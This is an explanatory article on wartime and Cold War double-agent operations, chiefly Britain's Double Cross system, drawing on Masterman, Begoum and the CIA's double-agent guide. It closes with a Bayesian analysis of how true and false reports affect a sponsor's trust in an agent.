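# Double agents and controlled sources: how counterintelligence takes over an adversary's spy network

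## What is a double agent, and why leave an enemy spy in place?

A double agent is a person who works as an agent for two intelligence or security services and deceives one of them on the instructions of the other. The service that gives the instructions is the controlling service. The deceived service, which still believes the agent is its own, is the sponsor. A captured radio can serve the same purpose, so the wider term "controlled source" covers any agent, radio or channel that one side believes it runs but the other directs.

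Governments have used double agents in most wars, usually for a single trick, but in the twentieth century some services used them much more extensively. During the Second World War, Britain took over the German spy network on its soil, while German counterintelligence did the same to agents Britain sent into the occupied Netherlands. During the Cold War, the Soviet, Cuban and East German services all deceived the CIA through agents it trusted.

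### Arrest, watch or take over

A security service that finds an enemy spy can arrest them, watch them or take them over.

Arresting a spy stops the spying at once and may produce a confession, a trial or a prisoner to trade. NCISA History's *NCIS Double Agent Operations* (2019), an account of the US Navy's investigators, mentions foreign intelligence officers convicted of espionage whom the United States later exchanged for prisoners in Eastern bloc countries. But the enemy also learns from an arrest that it has lost an agent. It can then change the codes and meeting places the agent knew and send somebody else, and the security service has to start looking again.

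Watching a spy is slower, but it can reveal the rest of the network. In the operation known as Ghost Stories, American counterintelligence worked for more than a decade against Russian "illegals", intelligence officers who lived in the United States under false identities. Ehrman (2024), in *What Are We Talking About Now, When We Talk About Counterintelligence?*, calls it a stunning success because it ended with the arrest of every such officer the Russian foreign service had in the country, and a swap for American and British sources in Russian prisons. The drawback is that the spy keeps spying, and although the watchers may learn what is leaking, they cannot control it.

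When a counterintelligence service takes over a spy, the sponsor keeps sending questions and money, and the service reads the questions and decides the answers. This option takes the most work and is hard to undo. The CIA's *Field Double Agent Guide* (1960), a secret manual for officers abroad, warned that running a double agent normally rules out prosecuting them afterwards, because a court may find that the government condoned the spying. An officer who may want a trial later has to plan for it from the start and preserve the evidence.

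### Who counts as a double agent

*Observations on the Double Agent*, by F. M. Begoum, gives the most careful public definition of a double agent. An unidentified writer used the name Begoum in the CIA's classified journal in 1962, according to Paperless Archives' *CIA Field Double Agent Manual*. Begoum defines a double agent as someone who does clandestine work for two services, gives at least one of them information about the other, and withholds something significant from one on the other's instructions. Begoum also allows for unwitting double agents, whom one service manipulates into damaging the side they think they serve, but considers them extremely rare.

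The most important thing a double agent does is withhold information from one side. As the CIA guide explains, an agent who tells both sides everything is only an unauthorised line of communication between two enemies, and neither gets an advantage from it.

In intelligence work, an agent is someone whom a service recruits and directs, and the staff member who does this is a case officer, or handler. A double agent is an agent of both sides. A penetration agent usually holds a staff job in one service and secretly works for another. Newspapers often call penetration agents double agents, but Orleans (2025), in *Beautiful in Another Context*, classifies Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who worked for the Soviet KGB, as a penetration agent, and Aleksandr Zhomov, whom the KGB sent to the CIA in the 1980s partly to protect Ames, as a double agent.

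Given the choice, counterintelligence officers prefer a penetration, meaning a source inside the enemy service. A well-placed insider already has that service's trust and access to its files, and nobody has to invent material for them to deliver. The U.S. Senate committee that investigated the American intelligence agencies, in its 1976 report, ranked defectors next, people who leave one side for the other and tell what they know. The receiving service must still check a defector's bona fides, the evidence that they are who they say they are and are not under enemy control, but it doesn't have to keep up a deception.

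Fabricators invent reports for personal gain. Nobody controls them, so Begoum does not count them as agents. They can mislead a service as badly as a double agent can, but there is no hostile plan behind their reports.

### How a case begins

Begoum traces almost all double-agent cases to one of three beginnings, and thinks the beginning affects the operation for the rest of its life.

Some double agent cases start when an enemy agent volunteers. Volunteers are usually called walk-ins, though some telephone, write a letter or send a go-between. According to the CIA guide, more than half of the agency's cases started this way, and these cases had benefited the agency more than any other kind. Volunteers choose to come, often to escape something. In half of the cases the agency had studied, the agent said that fear or duress was all or part of the reason they worked for the other side.

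The guide also listed agents' motives for serving the CIA. Money was the most common, at 77 per cent, followed by politics at 55 per cent and pleasure in secrecy at 50 per cent. Patriotism accounted for only 9 per cent. These figures are rough at best, because all the percentages in the list are consistent with a sample of just 22 agents, and the answers came from the agents and the officers who ran them. The guide noted possible wishful thinking. Officers cited a love of secrecy almost twice as often for agents' work for the CIA as for the same agents' work for the enemy, although a person who enjoys secrecy would presumably enjoy it when working for either side.

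A service may also detect an enemy agent and offer them work as a double. About a fifth of the cases that the CIA handled directly began this way. The agent agrees under open or implied threat, and rarely has a real change of loyalty. Begoum writes that many become "piston agents", who shuttle between the two sides and change their attitudes each time they cross. The exception is someone whom the enemy forced into spying and who is relieved to be found out. The guide describes detected-and-doubled cases as "frequently perilous and unprofitable" in peacetime, though somewhat safer where a local service with police powers shares the work. That assessment does not cover wartime, when a captor has far more complete power over the agent.

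A redoubled agent is similarly doubtful. The sponsor has discovered the deception and persuaded or forced the agent to reverse it.

The remaining origin is provocation. A service sends its own agent, called a dangle, to the enemy with an offer to change sides, and the agent conceals that the offer was the service's idea. Dangles often hide a second means of communication, such as another system of secret writing, through which they can report freely while the channel they have admitted to carries only what the enemy is meant to see. Begoum also describes a more patient version, the "stake-out", in which the service works out which citizens a rival would most like to recruit, recruits them first and waits.

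A dangle gives the service that sends it the best starting position on loyalty, because the agent already worked for that service. The CIA guide rated the CIA's chances of getting the upper hand as highest with agents who had served the CIA first, above average with walk-ins who came forward promptly and passed its tests, and poor with agents it had compelled.

A competent dangle looks exactly like a walk-in to the service that receives it, so the guide's finding that provocation was the least common origin is hard to interpret. The CIA could count only the provocations it had recognised, and it would have filed a successful one as a promising volunteer. Some of its officers feared that the true number was very large. The Black Vault (2026), which obtained a fuller text of the agency's 1963 interrogation manual, quotes estimates that up to seventy per cent of Soviet defectors over several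 years after 1955 proved to be controlled agents.

That figure probably reflects the CIA of the time as much as Soviet practice. James Angleton ran the CIA's counterintelligence staff from 1954 to 1974. Olson, who later headed the agency's Counterintelligence Center, names him in *The 10 Commandments of Counterintelligence* (2001) as a victim of the paranoia that the work breeds. A service will turn away its best sources if it believes no volunteers, and will end up with dangles if it believes them all.

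### What the controlling service gains

The most dependable benefit of a double agent is knowledge of the sponsor. A double agent can always report their own assignments, and the sponsor's questions show what it wants to know and, by implication, what it has not yet found out. The agent's equipment also provides information. Begoum reasons that a sponsor that issues a modern automatic transmitter must have good technical support.

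A skilful double can also learn names, training methods and security habits from case officers, who drink, brag and grow fond of their agents. A double may even lead the controlling service to other agents. If the local police arrest the double for spying, for example, Begoum advises leaving the rescue to the sponsor, which may have to reveal somebody new in order to help. The sponsor's payments can also serve as evidence, and the sponsor is spending that money, along with its officers' time, on a source that works against it.

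A double agent also lets the controlling service pass information to the enemy. This feed material can be true or false, but it usually begins with harmless truths that build up the agent's standing, since the sponsor is more receptive to reports from an agent it values. Later the controlling service may use the agent to mislead the sponsor about the service's capabilities or, with approval from the top of government, about national intentions. It can also plant an item and use a separate operation to see how the sponsor reacts.

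When a case is near its end, the double can try to recruit the sponsor's case officer. The double tells the officer that the operation has been a fraud for years, points out what headquarters will think of whoever ran it, and suggests changing sides. Olson wanted the CIA to make this approach much more often and thought one success in ten or twenty would justify it. That is a practitioner's judgement, not based on a count of past attempts, but the success rate he would accept is reasonable if the operation was closing anyway.

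Some of the benefit comes from making the enemy suspect operations that don't exist. NCISA History lists making hostile services wary of walk-ins among the Navy's aims. Its example is John Walker, the Navy man who offered his services to the Soviet Union and sold it secrets for years. A service that has been fooled by a few dangles, volunteers secretly controlled by the other side, may turn away a genuine volunteer like Walker.

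### What "control" means

Begoum defines control as a case officer's capacity to start, change or stop an agent's behaviour through physical or psychological leverage, whether the officer uses the leverage or only lets the agent know it is there. Control comes in degrees, and Begoum cautions against picturing a controlled agent as a puppet.

Outside a prison, a service can have little control over a double agent. An officer working abroad usually has no power of arrest. The agent regularly meets people from the other side, and an officer who pushes too hard may drive the agent to confess to them as a way out. The adversary service also has some control, because the agent must carry out its assignments convincingly. And a double agent with long experience may know the business better than the officer in charge, having seen two services from the inside.

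The controlling service even has to tolerate the sponsor's mistakes. The CIA guide lists some that its officers had watched: case officers who met agents at home, couriers with no training, and trips with no cover story. An officer tempted to correct these mistakes could only encourage the agent to complain, because a sudden improvement in the agent's security would itself look suspicious.

A service can often gain control of the agent's communications. Begoum regards at least partial control of these as essential, because whoever controls them controls much of what the agent can do. For a radio agent, full control would mean having an officer present at every transmission. The CIA guide described that as seldom feasible and recommended monitoring all traffic in both directions, which a service can do without the agent's knowledge. Even when a service completely controls the radio, a well-trained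 agent working under duress can appear to cooperate and still slip in a signal that warns the sponsor. Begoum notes that captured Soviet, British and German agents did this during the war.

Money is a gentler means of controlling a double agent. Begoum wants doubles to hand over whatever the sponsor gives them, since an agent who keeps some of it may become confused about which side they are on. Confiscating the payments causes resentment, though, and one solution is to bank them in a third country and promise the agent the whole sum when the operation ends successfully.

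### Four questions before taking someone on

Begoum sets out four questions for judging a candidate.

One or two interviews with a potential double agent usually yield enough information to run a polygraph test, search the files and check some leads to see whether the person has told everything. The service has to do this quickly because, as Begoum puts it, "it is not possible to un-recruit a man." The most dangerous omissions are earlier ties to an intelligence service and a hidden channel to the sponsor.

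Begoum uses "stayability" to describe a double agent's capacity to last, which includes both continued access to the sponsor and the nerve to keep going. Willing doubles outnumbered unwilling ones by seven to one in the CIA's cases. The guide compares the psychology of willing doubles to that of confidence tricksters, who are calm under pressure but become restless when nothing is happening and are then liable to drink or get into shady deals. Unwilling doubles work best in safe routine, but they are less reliable over a long operation because they want it to end and tend to make slips that will end it.

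Doubling an agent will yield little if the adversary doesn't trust them. Signs of trust are long service, a senior case officer, serious assignments, good training and a good communications system.

To run a double agent, a service needs a secure line to the agent and some control over the agent's communications with the sponsor. Controlling those communications is difficult even in good conditions and takes a lot of staff.

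A "no" to one or two of these questions need not rule out the case, but Begoum then wants unusually strong advantages elsewhere. The questions are also related, because an agent whom the sponsor fully trusts is the most valuable kind to double and also the kind the sponsor would pick for a provocation.

### A permitted channel to the enemy

Begoum tells officers never to forget that a double agent is "a condoned channel of communication with the enemy." Unlike an ordinary spy, who steals secrets against the government's will, a double agent delivers material with its permission. Some of that material has to be good, or the enemy will lose interest. One experienced officer complained to the U.S. Senate committee of "letting a lot of good stuff go to the enemy without much in return." Each classified document also needs clearance from the department that owns it, which can be very slow.

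For a long time, many in the CIA thought using double agents meant giving up too much. Ehrman, who worked in the CIA's Counterintelligence Center, learned early on that the agency's job was to collect information, not give it away, and wrote in 2009 that double agents and dangles were usually not worth the effort. By 2024, Ehrman had studied enough cases, many with the CIA as the victim, to call that view totally wrong, because a well-run operation can devastate the service it deceives. The cases that changed Ehrman's mind were successes, so they show how much a double agent can achieve but not how often one is worth the effort.

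The adversary also learns about the controlling service through the double agent. According to the CIA guide, officers who reassured themselves that a double knew only "my face and a cover name" were wrong in the great majority of cases. The guide advised them to run each operation, as far as they could, as though the agent would repeat everything to the other side.

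## How did Britain take over German espionage on its own soil?

During the Second World War, MI5, the British internal security service, controlled almost every agent Germany believed it had in Britain. The operation, known as the Double Cross system, began with one German agent's radio in September 1939 and lasted until May 1945.

Masterman (1972), in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, gives an insider's account of Britain's takeover of the German spy network. An Oxford don, he chaired the committee that approved what the agents told the Germans, and he wrote the account as a secret report in the summer of 1945, with access to the files. He is describing his own side's success, though he is frank about wasted chances. He says very little about the codebreaking that supported the operation, referring to it only as "secret sources".

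### A radio in a prison cell

Arthur Owens, a Welsh electrical engineer, often travelled to Germany on business and brought back technical information for the Admiralty. In 1936 MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, briefly employed him. Later that year the British intercepted a letter from Owens to a Hamburg post-office box that they knew German intelligence used. Owens confessed in December and said he had joined the Germans to penetrate them for Britain. Even in 1945, Masterman could not tell how much of this account was true.

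Owens's earlier work for MI6 made it awkward to prosecute him, so the authorities let him carry on while they read much of his mail. According to *Double Agent Snow*, a journal article on the case, he repeatedly offered to work for the British in the years before the war. They refused because they knew he was also working for the Germans.

In January 1939 the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, sent Owens a ticket for the cloakroom at Victoria Station, where a suitcase held a radio transmitter. He showed the transmitter to the police, who let MI6 examine it and then returned it to him. On 4 September, the day after Britain declared war, he telephoned an inspector and arranged to meet at Waterloo Station, where the inspector arrived with a detention order.

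Owens revealed where he had hidden the transmitter, and MI5 set it up in his cell at Wandsworth Prison. According to HistoryNet, he tapped out his messages while a warder who was an amateur radio operator watched. In the first message to get through, Owens asked for a meeting in Holland and a code for weather reports. German intelligence in Hamburg soon sent orders and questions. MI5 gave Owens the codename SNOW.

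Within weeks he met his German case officer in Rotterdam, and the Germans began telling him about their other agents. They put him in touch with a photographer, whom MI5 called CHARLIE, who worked for them only because they had threatened his brother in Germany. They also said that a woman near Bournemouth would pay him. Two letters arrived, each containing £20, and the British traced them to Mathilde Krafft and locked her up.

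SNOW's radio also helped British codebreakers. The operator assigned to the case learned to recognise the Hamburg station and noticed that it was also in contact with a ship off Norway. The type of code the Germans had given Owens was the basis of several other Abwehr codes.

MI5 never fully trusted Owens. The network around him had already done its most important work by the spring of 1941, when MI5 closed his case after he said he had confessed everything to the Germans. MI5 kept him in prison for the rest of the war.

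### How one controlled agent exposed the next

In the summer of 1940 Germany was preparing to invade Britain but had few agents there. The Abwehr could also no longer meet them in the cities of the Low Countries, which had been neutral until Germany conquered them. It therefore hurriedly sent new agents, mostly by parachute or small boat. Masterman counts more than twenty-five landings in Britain between September and November, while Spartacus Educational's *John Masterman* gives 21 arrests for the same months.

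The Abwehr forged identity cards for its new spies using details SNOW had sent by radio, so British officials could recognise the forgeries. Many of the spies also carried the address of an emergency contact, who almost always turned out to be an agent MI5 already controlled.

Gösta Caroli, a Swede, parachuted into England on 6 September and was arrested within hours. From British custody, he sent the Germans a message saying that he had hurt himself on landing and proposing to find shelter by posing as a refugee. They rejected the idea and told SNOW by radio to find him somewhere to stay, which put their new agent in the care of a network that MI5 was running. Meanwhile, MI5's interrogators promised Caroli that they would spare the life of a friend who had trained with him and was due to follow, and he told them what to expect.

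The friend was Wulf Schmidt, a Danish citizen, who landed in Cambridgeshire on the evening of 19 September. He had breakfast in a village café the next morning, struggled with the money and attracted the Home Guard's attention.

MI5 took Schmidt to Camp 020, its interrogation centre on the edge of London, where the staff went through each captured spy's life story in search of contradictions. He held out at first but broke down after his interrogators told him that Caroli had betrayed him. MI5 then offered, as it usually did, to spare his life if he worked for the British. In mid-October he made radio contact with Hamburg under the codename TATE.

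Timing a captured agent's first message was difficult. Weeks of silence would suggest that he had been caught, but an unwilling agent who transmitted early might still be hiding part of his story, including his security check. This was a prearranged feature of his messages whose absence or change would warn the Germans that he had been captured. Masterman describes two precautions. MI5 changed small details in the agent's draft, such as the date style and word order, in case one of them was a signal. It could also send one message, then pretend that the radio had broken down and use the time to continue the interrogation. A breakdown was believable because German equipment was so poor. Most of the early parachutists could not have contacted Germany by radio without help from British technicians.

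MI5 also had to find out whether the Germans had recorded the agent's style of Morse during training. If they had, only the agent could work the key. TATE sent his own messages until he fell ill and a British operator who had learned to imitate his style took over. MI5 never let TATE operate the set again, although he still helped write the messages.

Many captured parachutists were no use as double agents. According to Masterman, MI5 could use a spy only if it caught him almost immediately, hardly anyone knew about the arrest, he agreed, and MI5 understood the code. One man broke his ankle on landing, and too many people heard about it. He was also defiant, and the British executed him.

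TATE kept transmitting until 2 May 1945, hours before Hamburg fell. His biggest problem in the first year was money, because the Abwehr had expected the German army to arrive soon after him. It sent a parachutist with cash, but the British caught and later executed him. It then arranged for TATE to meet a Japanese man on a London bus, who passed him £200 inside a newspaper while police photographed them. The man walked straight back to the Japanese embassy, where he worked as an assistant naval attaché.

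The next payment was much larger. Dušan Popov, a Yugoslav whom MI5 called TRICYCLE, had told the British as soon as German intelligence approached him. In 1941 he told the Germans that a rich theatrical agent in London wanted to move money to America. If they paid Popov in dollars, the man would give £20,000 to anyone they named in England. They named TATE, so MI5 kept the money and learned whom the Abwehr trusted to hold its funds in Britain.

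The payment also meant TATE could afford to travel anywhere the Germans asked. MI5 therefore invented a farm job that left him free only on occasional weekends. He had supposedly taken it to stay out of the army.

### Who ran the agents

Caroli worked only briefly as the double agent SUMMER. In January 1941 he half-strangled the only guard in the house, tied him up and rode off on a motorcycle with a canoe lashed to it, hoping to reach the Continent by sea. The motorcycle broke down. MI5 concluded that it had paid too little attention to Caroli's state of mind, and from then on insisted that a case officer be personally responsible for each double agent.

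The case officers belonged to section B1(a) of MI5, under Colonel T. A. Robertson. There were usually about five, supported by a radio specialist and by staff who indexed the messages and analysed the German questions. Masterman thought that no officer should handle more than two major cases at once. An officer had to know what the agent had told the Germans months earlier, what the agent would boast or complain about, and how much money should be left. The file on SNOW alone ran to thirty-five volumes.

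Each agent needed a support staff. A cooperative parachutist might require a radio operator, two guards and a housekeeper, as well as an identity card and ration book that MI5 had to obtain without explaining why.

MI5 could run the agents but couldn't decide alone what they should say. When the Germans asked about an aircraft factory, somebody had to judge whether the agent was valuable enough to justify a true answer, and MI5 lacked the knowledge and authority to do so. It also needed a steady supply of true information for the agents to send. The case of one early agent, GIRAFFE, lapsed largely because MI5 had too little to give him.

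The armed forces and MI5 set up two bodies to solve this problem. The W Board, established in September 1940, initially consisted of the intelligence directors of the army, navy and air force, the chief of MI6 and the head of the MI5 division that included B1(a). A senior civil servant joined in 1941 to approve information about civilian matters. The board took responsibility for giving information to the enemy but left the weekly work to a subcommittee, the Twenty Committee, chaired by Masterman. The name is a pun, because twenty in Roman numerals is XX, a double cross.

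The committee met 226 times between January 1941 and May 1945. No message was supposed to go to Germany without written approval from the department concerned. HistoryNet quotes the committee's first instructions, which were to give the agents enough accurate information to keep the enemy's confidence. The committee also compared the agents' reports, because the Germans might lose trust in both spies if two of them contradicted each other on an obvious fact, and would also be suspicious if they agreed too closely.

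Nobody ever settled who was in charge of the agents. MI5 thought it ran them and the committee approved their messages, while the W Board apparently believed the committee ran them. Masterman admits the arrangement was unsound on paper and credits its success to people who did not press the interests of their own departments. The committee voted only once in four and a half years, when MI5's own representatives disagreed.

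Central control protected the agents from people who wanted quick results. Masterman points out that a naval officer would gladly sacrifice a double agent to save one ship. MI5 had spent years building up its agents and wanted to keep them for something bigger. Keeping them made possible the 1944 deceptions about the Normandy landings and the V-weapons.

### Agents who did not exist

Some of the most useful agents were notional agents, invented sub-agents whose reports the controlling service wrote. Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom MI5 called GARBO, had the largest network of them.

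Pujol became a double agent before any service controlled him. In January 1941 he offered to spy for Britain, but British officials turned him away. He then offered himself to the Germans in Madrid, reasoning that the British would value him more once he worked for the enemy. The Germans gave him secret ink, money and a list of questions, and in July he set off for England.

He went only as far as Lisbon, where for nine months he wrote long reports as though he were in Britain, using a guidebook, a map, an old railway timetable and whatever he could find in Portuguese bookshops. He invented three sub-agents, in the west of England, Glasgow and Liverpool. He could not add up their expenses in pounds, shillings and pence, but the Germans continued to believe him.

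Early in 1942 British intelligence learned that the Germans were making elaborate preparations to intercept a large convoy from Liverpool to Malta. No such convoy existed, and it later became clear that Pujol had made it up. MI5, now aware of what he could do, brought him to England that April.

The invented network then grew to include, among others, a waiter from Gibraltar and a seaman who supposedly carried documents to Lisbon. The sub-agent in Liverpool became a problem before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, because a real spy there would have seen ships that MI5 did not want to report. MI5 had him fall ill and stop writing. GARBO then told the Germans that he had gone north to find out what was wrong and learned that the man had died. MI5 put an obituary in the *Liverpool Daily Post*, and the Germans sent their sympathy to the widow. By the end of 1942 MI5 and the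 Germans both had files on six invented members, not counting the dead man.

A notional agent needs no guards and cannot decide to stop cooperating, and the controlling service can place one wherever it needs a report to come from. Masterman says that MI5 came to prefer notional agents for deception, though only late in the war. Keeping their stories consistent was difficult, and the GARBO files filled more than fifty volumes. Nobody can be relied on to remember an entirely invented acquaintance under questioning. So if a real double agent claimed to have a sub-agent and might have to meet the Germans in a neutral country, MI5 tried to introduce the double agent to a real person who matched the sub-agent's description.

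The Germans paid for these imaginary people as well as the real ones. They funded GARBO by giving pesetas to Spanish fruit merchants, who paid MI5 the equivalent in England. Masterman puts the total cash from Germany for all the agents between 1940 and 1945 at about £85,000, which made the system almost self-supporting. The Germans also wasted effort hunting for the convoy. Their greater loss was probably that a service that thinks it has a good network has less reason to build another.

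### Reading the reports about the reports

A controlling service usually judges its success by what the sponsor sends the agent. Money, praise and new questions suggest trust, and MI5 found the size of the payments a generally reliable guide. But a sponsor that had discovered the deception could send all of these too, to keep the channel open and mislead the controlling service, so the agent's messages alone may not show whether the sponsor is still deceived.

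MI5 could also track its double agents' reports through intercepted German radio messages. When a report reached an Abwehr station, the station often radioed it to Berlin in a different cipher. British codebreakers had been reading the Abwehr's hand ciphers since early in the war, and late in 1941 they also broke the Abwehr's version of the Enigma cipher machine. They could then read what German officers told each other about an agent. The double agents helped the codebreakers in return, because when the Germans re-enciphered a message that MI5 had written, the codebreakers already knew its contents.

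The decrypts showed MI5 that Berlin was receiving and believing the reports from MI5's agents. They also contained competing reports from sources that MI5 did not control. The most important of these sources, known as OSTRO, sent the Germans almost entirely false information about Britain. Because MI5 could read OSTRO's reports in the decrypts, it could adjust its own agents' reports during the V-weapon attacks to correct the overall picture.

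The decrypts also gave MI5 advance warning of agents' arrivals. Eddie Chapman, an English criminal whom the Germans had trained as a saboteur, parachuted into England in December 1942. MI5 already knew his mission, what equipment he would bring and that he had false teeth, so it could check his story when he surrendered. The decrypts did not show which side he was really on, so MI5 had to judge that from his behaviour. He became the double agent ZIGZAG.

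The case of HAMLET, an Austrian businessman in Lisbon who belonged to the Abwehr but worked with the British, suggests what happened when this information was scarce. In theory, his position inside the Abwehr made him an outstanding channel for deceiving it. But MI5 had less secret information about him than about its other agents, and doubted his motives for a long time. Masterman gives this as one reason MI5 never took full advantage of him.

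Secrecy limited the use of the decrypts even inside the Twenty Committee. Until June 1942, the representatives of the home defence authorities and the army in Britain were officially not allowed to know about them. Some members therefore could not see the best evidence when the committee discussed whether the Germans trusted an agent.

### How many agents were there?

MI5 had files on about 120 double agents, the figure popular accounts often give for the size of the system. The number of working spies was lower because many of the cases never developed. Masterman also notes that some of the agents operated from Iceland or Canada.

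*Double cross*, a short history of the operation, states that Britain executed thirteen German agents during the war and that more than three times as many actively cooperated with MI5. That means at least forty agents cooperated, though not all at the same time. The planners chose nine agents, counting GARBO as one, for the deception that covered the North African landings in 1942.

### Did MI5 really control the whole system?

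Masterman famously claimed that "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country." He limited this claim to the period between the fall of France in 1940 and the return of British armies to France in 1944. It also covered only agents' reports. The Germans still had aerial photographs, intercepted radio messages, prisoners, newspapers and neutral embassies.

MI5 was slow to believe that it controlled the enemy's network. At the beginning of 1941 it suspected so only "dimly, very dimly", in Masterman's words. There were already signs. The Germans had used SNOW's organisation to pay SUMMER and had given TATE the address of another controlled agent for emergencies. When Popov was asked to prove his good faith, he gave MI5 the name of Germany's best and most secret agent in Britain, who turned out to be GIRAFFE. The Germans' choice of TATE to receive the £20,000 that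 summer was further evidence, but final confirmation came only gradually, from the decrypts.

Until then MI5 wrote every message as though undiscovered spies might contradict it. Masterman later thought this had wasted opportunities for deception. The caution was reasonable at the time, because MI5 had no direct way to count the spies it had missed.

Britain missed one German agent for months. A man using the name Ter Braak was found dead in a Cambridge air-raid shelter on 1 April 1941. He had lived in lodgings in the city since November and had killed himself, apparently after running out of money. Masterman thought he was probably a parachutist who had never managed to contact Germany, and perhaps the only one to escape capture.

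After the war the Allies searched the German intelligence records for agents they had overlooked. Norman Holmes Pearson, an American who had worked in wartime counterintelligence, wrote in his foreword to Masterman's book that the records gave no reason to doubt the claim that Britain had controlled German espionage on its soil. Later accounts broadly agree. *A Pioneering Experiment* (2014), an article in the CIA's journal, describes the British programme as having neutralised German intelligence operations in Britain.

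MI5 controlled the agents whom Germany had sent or recruited as its own, with Ter Braak as the known exception, but it did not control every person in Britain who gave the Germans information. Neutral diplomats were the main limit on its control. The Spanish embassy housed a considerable espionage ring, and MI5 passed documents to the Germans through it without controlling everyone involved. In February 1942 the British arrested one of the ring's members, the press attaché Calvo, which ended the career of the double agent who had been using him.

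### Why did it work?

Geography probably mattered most. Early in 1940, a German businessman could still visit England from the Low Countries to discuss a patent bandage. After June, legal travellers from the Continent had to come through Sweden or Portugal, and MI5 could examine them. When the Allies reopened traffic with France and Belgium in 1944, Masterman no longer thought anyone could rule out an undetected spy, even though MI5 was more experienced than ever.

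The poor quality of the German agents only partly explains Britain's success. The parachutists of 1940 were badly trained, and their capture gave MI5 much of its early network. But later agents were better prepared, and some of the best double agents, including Popov and Pujol, had wanted to work for Britain from the start, so better training by the Abwehr would not have made them loyal to Germany.

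German carelessness also helped. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 1)* asks why the Twenty Committee let agents, especially GARBO, transmit so much when any competent security service would have located real spies doing the same. The Germans missed the obvious conclusion that the British controlled these agents, partly because many Abwehr officers owed their positions to the agents they ran.

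Codebreaking and central direction allowed MI5 to turn captured spies into a system. MI5 had working double agents before it could read much Abwehr traffic, but the decrypts gave it the confidence to use them boldly. The W Board and the Twenty Committee supplied the true information that the agents needed. Without it, they would have faded away, as GIRAFFE did.

Masterman considered the integrity of the British officers their one clear advantage over the Abwehr, whose staff too often protected agents for money or prestige. He thought wartime conditions explained more of the British success, because they favour the security service over the spy. Everybody is suspicious, officials constantly check papers, and it is hard to send a message out. He made an exception for occupied countries, where he expected a friendly population to protect agents. But in the occupied Netherlands, the Abwehr took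 over a network of agents sent from London.

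## What may a controlled agent tell the enemy, and what makes the enemy believe it?

Most of the feed material that a controlling service passes to the sponsor is true. True reports build the sponsor's trust in the agent, and the controlling service may later risk that trust on a lie. This trust is the agent's credibility budget.

### From question to answer

Feed often begins with a question from the sponsor, such as what a certain factory makes. The case officer records the question and its date, as Begoum recommends for every assignment the sponsor sets, and works out what this agent could discover. A farm worker could count the lorries at the factory gate or buy one of the workers a drink, but he could not get the production figures. Begoum warns against feed beyond the agent's access, and would usually rather let agents carry out their assignments themselves than give them the answers.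 An agent who has stood outside the factory can describe it if the sponsor questions him.

The officer then drafts a reply and sends it to the department that owns the secret, which can approve, change or reject it. In wartime Britain, the members of the Twenty Committee obtained these approvals. If the department rejects the draft, the agent still needs something to send, perhaps a story that a guard told him to move on. False information needs more approval than true information, and Begoum tells officers not even to plan a deception until headquarters has agreed.

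After the reply is sent, the officer records exactly what the agent passed, which department cleared it and when. This record helps keep later reports consistent with earlier ones. If the agent turns out to have been loyal to the sponsor all along, the record shows what the service has lost. It also protects the officer by proving that somebody with the authority to release the secret did so.

### Cheap truths and costly ones

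The safest material for a controlled agent to send is true information that the enemy already knows or could easily find out. It does little at first to show that the agent is genuine, since a controlled agent could also have sent it, but it can build trust later if the enemy confirms it. Before the Normandy landings, MI5's double agents reported small details such as the badges on soldiers' uniforms and the markings on vehicles. When German troops met some of those units in battle, they saw the same badges, and German intelligence trusted the agents more.

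A service can make a more valuable truth harmless by delivering it too late. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, one of the agents posted an accurate warning to the Germans. The letter was postmarked before the landings, but the British authorities held it back so that it arrived after the troops were ashore. The Germans were impressed, because the agent had evidently known in time. A service can't do this often, or the sponsor will notice that the agent's best news is always late.

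True information that really helps the enemy is the most persuasive material a controlled agent can pass, because the enemy doubts that an opposing service would part with it. In Operation SHOCKER, American officials gave the Soviet Union such information about nerve gas. Begoum describes an officer facing a volunteer whose information is too sensitive for any service to give away just to establish an agent's bona fides. Even then, Begoum does not rule out a provocation, and says the Soviet services have sacrificed valuable information to build confidence in an important double agent.

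Falsehood is what the other three kinds of feed make possible. It is also the only kind that can expose the agent.

### How much trust does a true report earn?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, can roughly quantify the credibility budget. The sponsor starts with some odds that the agent is genuine. For each report, it multiplies those odds by the chance that a genuine agent would have sent such a report, divided by the chance that a controlled agent would have.

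Suppose the sponsor starts with even odds that an agent is genuine. Suppose also that 90 per cent of a genuine agent's reports are true, because real spies sometimes misread a badge or believe a boastful sergeant, and that 80 per cent of a controlled agent's reports are true. Each true report then multiplies the odds that the agent is genuine by 0.90/0.80, or 1.125. Ten true reports multiply them by about 3.25, which raises the sponsor's confidence in the agent from 50 to about 76 per cent.

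A false report multiplies the odds by 0.10/0.20, which halves them. Belief falls to about 62 per cent, so a single lie doesn't ruin the agent, but it takes about six more true reports to regain the lost trust.

The result depends heavily on how truthful the controlled agent is:

| Share of a controlled agent's reports that check out | Belief that the agent is genuine after ten true reports | Belief after one false report follows |
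|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 62% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 26% | 100% |

In the middle row, the controlled agent is right just as often as a genuine one, so the sponsor learns nothing from the agent's record. In the bottom row, the controlling service never lies, and a perfect record becomes suspicious because a genuine agent would probably have made a mistake by then. The first mistake would clear the agent, since only a genuine one could have made it. No sponsor knows these percentages, but the pattern gives a controlling service good reason to include some ordinary errors in the agent's reports.

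The middle row is the most useful to a deceiver. The service can send one false report in ten without losing any trust, and it can choose which one. A genuine agent's mistakes are more or less random, and most are about unimportant things. A controlled agent can be right about nine regiments and wrong about where the army will land. A simple count of true and false reports doesn't measure the damage, which depends on which report is false.

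A careful sponsor could score the important reports separately. Suppose a genuine agent gets an important question wrong one time in ten and a controlled agent always lies about it. One false answer then lowers the probability that the agent is genuine from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. But important questions are rare, and the sponsor often learns the true answer only after acting on the false one.

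The same arithmetic shows why it is worth telling the enemy some truths that harm your own side. Suppose 30 per cent of genuine agents would ever deliver a document of a certain value, but only 3 per cent of controlled agents would. Delivering it multiplies the odds that the agent is genuine by ten, as much as about twenty harmless truths would, and raises the enemy's belief in him from 50 to 91 per cent. If controlling services are more willing to release such documents, and 15 per cent of controlled agents would deliver one, belief rises only to 67 per cent.

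All these figures come from multiplying the odds as if each report were separate evidence, although ten reports about one regiment may amount to a single observation. The figures also depend on the starting odds. A case officer who is already 95 per cent sure of an agent is still about 90 per cent sure after one false report, and many Abwehr officers had strong personal reasons to start out that confident.

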